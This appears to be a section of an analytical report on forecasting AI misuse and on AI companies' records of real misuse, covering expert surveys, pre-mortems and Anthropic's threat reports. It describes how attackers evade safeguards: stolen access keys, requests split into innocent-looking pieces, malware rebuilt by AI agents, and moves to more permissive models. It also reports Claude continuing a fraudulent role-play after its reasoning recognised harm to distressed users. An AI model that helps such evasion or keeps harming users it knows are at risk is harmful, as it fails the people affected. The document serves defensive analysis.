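*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of harms. It reports a Delphi study that ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than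 $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a similar scale to something like democracy.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. They gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%). This fell to 12% in a scenario where organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, and no risk fell below 5%.

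The 21% covers more than misuse of a chatbot. The category includes states that develop autonomous weapons and lone criminals with ordinary software, and a computer worm that cost $100 billion without killing anyone would count. The fall to 12% is even harder to interpret because Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the mitigations in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined stricter laws and another better classifiers. The researchers also did not ask which measures would work.

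Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks as if independent, because they did not ask for a combined estimate and catastrophes are probably correlated. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance, this calculation would put the chance of at least one by 2030 at 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

The choice of experts probably raised the figures. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from their database or on the recommendation of colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Roughly 40% of the panel joined in other ways, including by nominating themselves on a public form. People who worry about AI have more reason to spend hours on such a survey. Experts also rated only the risks they specialised in, and people tend to specialise in risks they take seriously. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and add that experts in a subject often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities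 than superforecasters do.

Excluding the specialists would not solve this, since a generalist may not know enough to tell 24 AI risks apart. The confidence interval shows only how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, who could all be wrong in the same direction.

A survey's overall forecast also depends on how researchers combine the answers. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 60%, the median is 1% and the mean is 6.9%. The Delphi study reports means, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. In the survey about Active Site's trial, the middle half of the first-round answers on outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so the choice between mean and median could change the headline figure a great deal.

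| Survey | What people estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk* | Yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 | 0.3%, or 1.5% with certain AI abilities (median expert) |
| Parry and colleagues | Chance in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% before the trial results, 0.2% after (median) |
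| Saeri and colleagues | Five-year chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks | 21%, or 12% with mitigations (mean) |

A yearly risk of 1.5% comes to about 7% over five years, still only a third of the Delphi figure. The surveys don't necessarily contradict each other, because the Delphi category is much broader. But someone could pick a figure from this table to make the risk look either high or low.

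### Why rare events are so hard to score

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a terrible epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. The chance of ten years without one is 97% if the first is right and 86% if the second is. Ten quiet years would therefore barely help us decide between them, even though the second estimate is five times the first. Even a quiet century, which has a 74% chance under the first forecast and 22% under the second, would not establish which is right, and the AI models in question would be out of use long before it ended.

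Forecasters have no record of AI-enabled catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a further difficulty, the Lucretius problem, which is people's tendency to infer future risks only from what has already happened. Analysts may therefore fail to list the event that matters, and they cannot give a probability to an event they have not listed. The paper proposes generating catastrophic scenarios systematically and pairing them with estimates of the damage.

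According to *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, 2026), the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and it should require the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would give companies and governments a sense of what a disaster might cost. But the estimated cost of an attack that never happens is as hard to check as its estimated probability, so the exercise is more useful for planning than for finding out who forecasts well.

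### The pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people assume something has already gone wrong and work backwards to explain how. For the German fraud, a bank's staff might imagine that it is December 2027 and customers have lost €50 million to emails written with AI. Someone might suggest that the fraudsters opened accounts faster than the bank could check them, and the bank could then review its checks. Staff who are asked whether anything could go wrong may prefer to sound confident, but in a pre-mortem, finding problems is their task.

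The same method can test a forecast. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a version for language models that make predictions. The model works through a scenario in which the consensus forecast was much too high, then one in which it was much too low, and looks for the assumption that failed in each. Considering both directions helps because a detailed story of a disaster can make the disaster seem more likely than it is. Bank staff who have spent an afternoon imagining the €50 million loss should also spend some time imagining a year in which losses stayed flat.

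*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October 2026, applies the method to terrorism. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that it presents as falsifiable. Co-author Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, told the Harvard Gazette that he and his colleagues hope to help prevent such an attack or, if one happens, to make the debate afterwards better informed so that it doesn't happen again (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*).

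The paper counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That makes its predictions easier to check than the Delphi estimates, which concern harms thousands of times deadlier. Casper described two expectations to Pazzanese that outsiders could compare with a real event:

- The harm will probably come through biology, chemistry or hacking, the areas that companies and government institutes already concentrate on.
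- The attackers will probably have used either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards.

Investigators could establish fairly easily whether a model was open-weight. "Poor safeguards" is harder to judge, because almost any closed model that helped with a massacre would look poorly guarded afterwards. The prediction would be much easier to prove wrong, and more informative, if it used a measure taken before the attack, such as FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to find a universal jailbreak. An attack would then count against the prediction if the model had been expensive to jailbreak, and in its favour if it had been cheap.

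Other work points to a different type of harm from the one Casper expects. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional terrorist attacks as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Antonia Juelich, another author of the pre-mortem, reports in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, already uses AI in combat and in its daily operations. If the first attack to kill more than 50 people with AI's help involves guns or ordinary explosives, Casper's expectation will have been wrong. The paper's own predictions might still be correct, because they concern the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack.

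CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. This may well be right, and it fits what Juelich describes. But the paper names no event or date that would prove the forecast wrong, and a single terrible attack would not necessarily do so.

Casper's two expectations are about what a major attack would look like, not whether or when one will happen, so they can't be tested unless one does. The pre-mortem can still be worth doing, because a government can fix a weakness the exercise exposes without knowing how likely anyone was to exploit it.

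### Forecasts that someone could check

The 2025 State of AI Report, an annual review by an investor, predicted an AI-enabled security incident so severe that NATO or the United Nations would hold an urgent meeting in response. This is a rare prediction about misuse with a visible outcome, since anyone can see whether such a meeting takes place. But a meeting would reflect how alarmed governments were, which depends on politics as well as on damage.

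Forecasts of everyday crimes are easier to score than forecasts of catastrophes, because each year brings a new result. A forecaster could predict how much German pensioners will report losing to fake bank emails in 2027 and check the prediction against police figures within months, but those figures would not show how much of the loss was due to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled scams remain limited. Without better records, a forecast of the total can be right for the wrong reasons. It would help to forecast separately how many of the emails police will trace to an AI model and how much the average victim will lose, so that an error shows which part of the reasoning was wrong.

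After seeing Active Site's biology results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Models have improved a lot since the summer of 2025, so a repeat could show whether these forecasters overcorrected after overestimating AI the first time.

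## Records of real misuse

Anthropic and OpenAI search their own services for misuse and publish some of what they find. These accounts are the most direct evidence of what people have done with models, although the companies decide which cases to publish. For example, police figures on losses from fake bank emails do not show which emails a model wrote, but the company that runs the model may still have the conversation in which someone asked for the emails.

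### How companies find misuse

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators work. They get leads from automated detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. They review the activity to learn what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. Afterwards they ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve safeguards, and share some of it with governments and other companies.

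In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Investigators followed up and found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic also gets leads from other organizations. A group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner tipped Anthropic off about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics.

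An AI company can see an operation while someone is still preparing it, which a social media site or a police force usually can't. In Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), Ben Nimmo, who leads investigations of such operations at OpenAI, said his team could connect a Chinese campaign's posts on X with articles on Latin American news sites only because it had seen the operators use ChatGPT for both. Once the text leaves the service, the AI company has to rely on public reporting and other companies to learn whether anyone read it.

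A threat intelligence report presents a selection of these investigations. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical, so they show what some people have done but not how many people do it.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only those banned accounts for which investigators had enough detail to classify the techniques involved. Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

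Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their score adds its components together, whereas SaferAI's estimates of damage multiply several factors. Someone who has built working malware but has no known victims therefore still gets a substantial score. This helps investigators decide which cases need attention, but a rise in the scores does not mean that damage rose by the same amount.

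### Anthropic's report of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts them into seven areas of harm: hacking, surveillance, fraud, influence operations, conventional weapons, the misuse of biology and illicit distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and Anthropic calls it illicit when a company does it covertly, on a large scale and without permission.

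The report describes nine influence operations, six weapons cases, five biology cases and one fraud network. These counts depend on what investigators looked for, what they found and what Anthropic thought was worth publishing, so they don't measure how common each kind of misuse is.

For the hacking cases, Anthropic tries to judge uplift, which it describes as how much more harm the actor caused with AI than they would have caused without it. It considers speed, scale and depth, but doesn't score any of them numerically. An investigator can see that one person attacked dozens of organisations and judge that this would once have taken a team. But unlike researchers in a controlled trial, the investigator has no comparison group to show what the same person could have done without AI.

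Four cases illustrate the range of people involved. In the first, a Russian-speaking operator spied on governments, diplomats and drone makers, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data. The biggest change was in speed. Once a security product can recognise a piece of malware, the attacker normally has to spend time building a replacement. Here, AI agents identified when the malware was being detected and rebuilt it themselves. Anthropic says attackers could, "at least in theory", now get around detections faster than defenders can develop them.

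In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking activist did the work of a team of hackers and a team of software engineers in attacks on European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist used Claude for a month, through access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist also built a search engine that let anyone search tens of millions of records by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

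The third case is in Mali, where a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks and can produce a dossier on any phone number. At the consultant's request, producing a dossier no longer requires a warrant. Claude did not analyse anyone's calls, but it did engineering work that the service might otherwise have had to hire a team to do. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban did not shut down the platform because it runs on local computers with local models.

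The fraud network is the closest case to the German bank emails. An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, or nearly 170,000 messages a day. If one person can write a message a minute for eight hours, matching that volume would take about 350 people working every day. The studio hired some people, mainly for video calls and other tasks that Claude couldn't do. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much money the users lost.

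The dating apps also show why a safeguard that examines one conversation at a time can miss fraud. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, and the instructions to the model did not reveal how the studio made its money. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, including harm to users who were seriously ill or in distress, but Claude stayed in character.

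### The models people misused

Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, except in one distillation case. The other misuse it found involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

Safeguards are part of the explanation. A researcher who spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu could use only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because classifiers blocked this kind of work on stronger models. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded its attempts. Its staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

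Misuse also depends on opportunity. Anthropic announced the first Mythos model only in April 2026, and the general public has no access to the Mythos models. We also can't tell how much misuse of the strongest models went undetected.

Not all the models involved were weak. Someone used Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The most capable model overall is not always the best at a particular harmful task. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Opus 5 outperformed both Mythos models at writing software to steer a simulated drone.

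The cases show that a model can be useful for serious misuse even if it isn't its developer's best. They provide much less evidence about the dangers of the best models, such as an attacker using Astra to build browser exploits, because OpenAI released Astra only in September.

### New exploits and cheaper attacks

Anthropic argues that AI's help across the whole attack is a greater risk than mass-produced exploits, and that people who worry about the exploits overlook it. It says this help lets an attacker work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. Constantin (2026) sums this up as "cheaper attacks, not new ones" in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

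Most of the cases support the argument. Attackers got in with stolen passwords, fraudulent emails and flaws that the victims had not fixed, and none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. But one person could do more work than before. Some break-ins took only two or three hours, and individual operators handled dozens of victims at once. A better exploit adds little if stolen passwords already get an attacker into most targets. Help with finding victims and sorting stolen data lets the attacker rob more of them.

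This seems to conflict with SaferAI's risk models, in which the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of added damage. Anthropic's cases suggest that the models may have underestimated how much AI would increase the number of attacks. But Anthropic's investigators chose striking cases, so attackers with many victims are probably overrepresented.

Of the 832 accounts in Guru and colleagues' larger sample, 69% used AI to develop tools such as malware, and only 6.5% used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Most of these people used AI to prepare attacks rather than to run them from start to finish. In the September report, by contrast, AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of cases. Part of it may also come from timing, since the larger sample ends in March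 2026 and had begun to shift towards work inside victims' networks.

New exploits also play a larger part in the September cases than readers might infer from Anthropic's argument. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran an automated search for unknown flaws, and one part of it produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The French-speaking activist used a previously undocumented flaw to break into at least four websites. These flaws were of familiar types, so Anthropic can say that no operation depended on a wholly new technique, but defenders still have no patch for a flaw they don't know about.

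Anthropic is probably right about the attacks it has seen. Its argument is weaker as a forecast, because its evidence comes from models that were not its strongest and from attackers who already had easier ways in. What limits attackers could change if companies protect their passwords better or if exploits come to take almost no effort to develop.

OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds already cover part of this risk, since both can apply to a model that carries out a whole attack. A benchmark of browser exploits would not measure most of what the attackers in Anthropic's cases gained, so tests also need to measure the cost and speed of an entire operation.

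### Observed harms and thresholds

Companies set capability thresholds to prevent the most serious harms. If the thresholds cover the right areas, we might expect them to match at least the most serious misuse that investigators find. The table compares Anthropic's seven areas with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Harm area | Example in Anthropic's report | OpenAI capability threshold? |
|---|---|---|
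| Cyber operations | Russian-speaking operator spies on governments | Yes |
| Biological misuse | Researcher plans experiments on bird flu | Yes |
| Influence operations | Russian-run propaganda on Central African radio | No, since OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 |
| Surveillance | Consultant builds phone monitoring in Mali | No |
| Scams and fraud | Studio runs fake dating profiles | No, though Meta has one for large-scale fraud |
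| Conventional weapons | Cell in Yemen develops a guided rocket | No |
| Illicit distillation | Chinese AI companies copy Claude's abilities | No |

Only two of the seven areas have a threshold. Distillation is a special case because the harm comes from what people do with the copied model, which does not keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous skills in biology or hacking even when the conversations it was trained on contain little about those subjects.

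The biology cases match the thresholds less well than the table suggests. Anthropic notes that every frontier laboratory's safety framework refers to biological risk. OpenAI's High threshold concerns help for novices, but all five published cases involve working scientists, several of them in state-backed programmes. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists meant any harm. In two cases, researchers redesigned venoms and toxins, and the classifier mostly let them continue. It was working as intended, because Anthropic designed it to keep novices from obtaining known biological weapons. The company now thinks it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

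The threshold for novices still makes sense, because a novice with a virus could do enormous harm and a company has to act before the first such case appears in its records. But it does not cover the scientists Anthropic found, whose skills and equipment already put them much closer to making something dangerous.

The evidence on influence operations partly supports OpenAI's decision. Anthropic rated eight of the nine operations it reported on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays within a single community on one platform, to Category Six. It put one in Category One, three in Two, three in Three and one in Four. The highest-rated was the Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic, which had a radio station. Another operation published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and drew little visible response. These operators could produce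 as much text as they wanted, so what limited them was evidently the difficulty of reaching an audience.

None of this shows what would happen if a model became far better than people at changing minds. The operators mostly used Claude to write, translate and organise, and a low score for reach doesn't measure how persuasive the content was. Reach can also be a poor measure of harm. An Iranian opposition network used an AI copy of a real activist's account to talk to the activist's contacts inside Iran, where even a small audience could face serious consequences.

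Surveillance and conventional weapons are harder to leave out. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, argues that the cost of analysts protects many people from being tracked. The Malian platform might meet several of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a capability. The path to harm is plausible, since Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists. One consultant's ability to build such a system might also count as net new, and nobody can undo an abduction. But the platform might not meet the severity criterion, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

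A missile could meet the severity criterion more easily. The cell in northern Yemen was also working on a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, and used Claude in place of human software engineers. Claude blocked many of its requests but not all of them. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. Hardware remained an obstacle, but the cell already had some and needed software, which a model can help write.

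These cases are a good reason to test for these abilities before release, especially when the model is open-weight, because its developer can't respond to misuse by banning accounts. They don't prove that every harm area needs a threshold that can stop a release. A company that hosts its own model can respond in other ways, such as banning accounts, and Anthropic recently introduced classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives without needing a threshold for either.

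### What other observers have seen

OpenAI has found a similar mix of AI and older methods in influence operations. On 8 October 2026, it announced that it had banned accounts behind campaigns from Russia and Iran. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a supposed research centre in Latin America that Russians appear to have controlled through an invented identity. Its local staff seem to have done their research in good faith, without knowing who employed them. They wrote much of what the centre published, while the Russians used ChatGPT for tasks such as forging leaked documents. The Iranian campaign used seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026).

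OpenAI also learned what the operators were telling their superiors, because the Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes how the operators took credit for false stories in news outlets and for a response from a member of the European Parliament. Such reports are useful evidence of what the operators were trying to do but weak evidence of success, since people tend to exaggerate their successes to their bosses. OpenAI therefore looked into the campaigns' impact itself and found that false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

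A smaller Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August supports the same conclusion. Its accounts promoted a self-described expert institute, and OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* says AI had made routine work such as drafting and translation cheaper, but the campaign still needed operators, infrastructure and a political aim.

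Governments learn about attacks from victims, so they can detect misuse of models that no AI company is monitoring. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking frameworks, which attackers combine with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. It said the attackers were not exploiting any new kinds of weakness. The NCSC, which does not sell AI models, thus gives an account consistent with Anthropic's, in which attackers use familiar methods at a lower cost.

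Three weeks earlier, the NCSC had said at the launch of its annual review that AI was helping software makers find and fix far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible because attackers can use AI to break in through old weaknesses more often without exploiting the newly discovered ones.

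A surge in known flaws could lead to more exploited flaws even if attackers exploit the same share as before. In a hypothetical example, researchers record 50,000 flaws one year and 100,000 the next, and attackers exploit 2% in both years. The number of exploited flaws then doubles from 1,000 to 2,000.

Even such a doubling would not show how much damage attackers did, because each exploited flaw counts once, whether it let a criminal into a single shop or opened ten thousand company networks. Attackers may also not exploit some of the newest flaws until later. Defenders use AI to search for flaws too, so a growing list can mean that software is becoming safer, provided people install the fixes before attackers use the flaws.

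### What the records cannot show

The number of cases a company reports depends on how well it detects misuse. Suppose 1,000 gangs use a model for bank fraud every year, and the company catches 5% of them one year and 10% the next. It bans 50 gangs and then 100. Misuse appears to have doubled, although the number of gangs has not changed.

Attackers also try to stay out of the records. Some split a project into innocent-looking pieces, and others use stolen keys so that their activity looks like a legitimate customer's. The platform for life-science researchers sent its traffic through a service that retained no data. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that an operation may use different AI models at different points, so each company sees only part of it. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for images and suggested replies.

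A company can better estimate how common misuse is by searching systematically than by picking out striking cases. In one such search, on biology, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have served harmful ends. The five published cases alone would have given a far more alarming impression. But the search covered only activity that Anthropic could link to such institutions, and 30 days is too short to show a trend.

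AI companies can't see most misuse of open-weight models because developers can't monitor the people using them. These models appear in the records mainly when someone also uses a hosted model. One Chinese researcher, for example, ran a local model alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences. As hosted models become better guarded, more attackers may switch to open-weight ones, which in tests have been more likely to comply with harmful requests. AI companies would then record less misuse even if the total amount stayed the same.

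The records can't show what would have happened without AI. The people in Anthropic's weapons cases already had expertise and hardware, and might have written the software themselves more slowly or hired someone to write it. Another company's model might also have been good enough. After Claude refused some biology questions from the research platform's users, the platform began sending such questions to more permissive models. In that case, Claude's marginal contribution may have been small even if AI as a whole helped the researchers a great deal.

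Outsiders can check only some of what the companies report. The National (2026) quotes a critic on X who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable claims without asking meaningful questions. Anthropic has commercial reasons to present itself as vigilant, and in the distillation cases it is accusing its competitors. Several cases have independent support. Microsoft had already published a report on one of the Russian-speaking operator's techniques, and journalists had described a surveillance company's products three years before Anthropic found someone building something similar. Such evidence supports Anthropic's account of who these people are and what they were doing, but only Anthropic can see how much Claude helped them. For the biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and most of the biological agents. This protects people who may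 have done nothing wrong, but it makes the cases almost impossible to check.

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, biosecurity specialist David Stiefel sensibly advises readers neither to dismiss the findings nor to overreact to them. He also finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the misuse it describes, but a company can only report misuse it has detected. Disruption was also sometimes only partial. The operator of the research platform was back within days of the ban, and the Malian surveillance system was already beyond Anthropic's reach.

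The records contain no AI-enabled epidemic and no attack on the scale that the thresholds are meant to prevent. Such events are so rare that a few years would probably pass without one even if the danger were real.

### How cases change the tests

A detected case can correct a threat model by showing who the actors are and where they need help. For example, after Anthropic's investigators found people using Claude to write software for attack drones, the company's Frontier Red Team built tests of the same skill. The team published the tests together with the report on misuse and explained that it had chosen drones partly because of this finding.

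In one test, a model writes software to guide a simulated drone to a vehicle, then revises it using the results of each flight. On the easiest setting, with a parked and brightly coloured vehicle, Opus 5 hit the target in 80% of launches, Kimi K3 (an open-weight model from China) in 15%, and Sonnet 5 in 5%. Across all nine settings, the hit rate was 20% for Opus 5 and 1.6% for Kimi K3, and no model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged or evading the drone.

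The team also tested skills that are useful for surveillance, such as working out where a photograph was taken. Across 6,000 photographs, Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres. The top human players of a similar guessing game had a median error of 151 kilometres, though with different images. Kimi K3's median error was 385 kilometres, but it placed 16.7% of the photographs to within one kilometre, so it could already help someone surveil a person they had many photographs of.

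These tests share the usual weaknesses of capability tests. A simulated drone never has a faulty motor, for example, and Anthropic acknowledges that nothing can replace trials with real hardware. But the results are easier to interpret because investigators had already found people who wanted the skills being tested. A test invented without such cases may measure a skill that no attacker wants.

Records can also lead directly to changes in safeguards. Guru and colleagues found that using AI to move through a victim's network was the strongest sign of high risk, and that the number of techniques an account used did not distinguish the most dangerous accounts. Anthropic updated its classifiers to look for such behaviour and began developing ways to detect AI agents that carry out many steps of an attack on their own.

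If investigators find misuse mainly in activity their classifiers flag, and the company uses those findings to improve the classifiers, it will get steadily better at catching the same kinds of people. Tips from journalists, victims and rival companies help to prevent this, as do random checks of activity that no classifier has flagged. Sharing information also helps, because the German gang's emails might look harmless to the AI company until a bank reports where they ended up.
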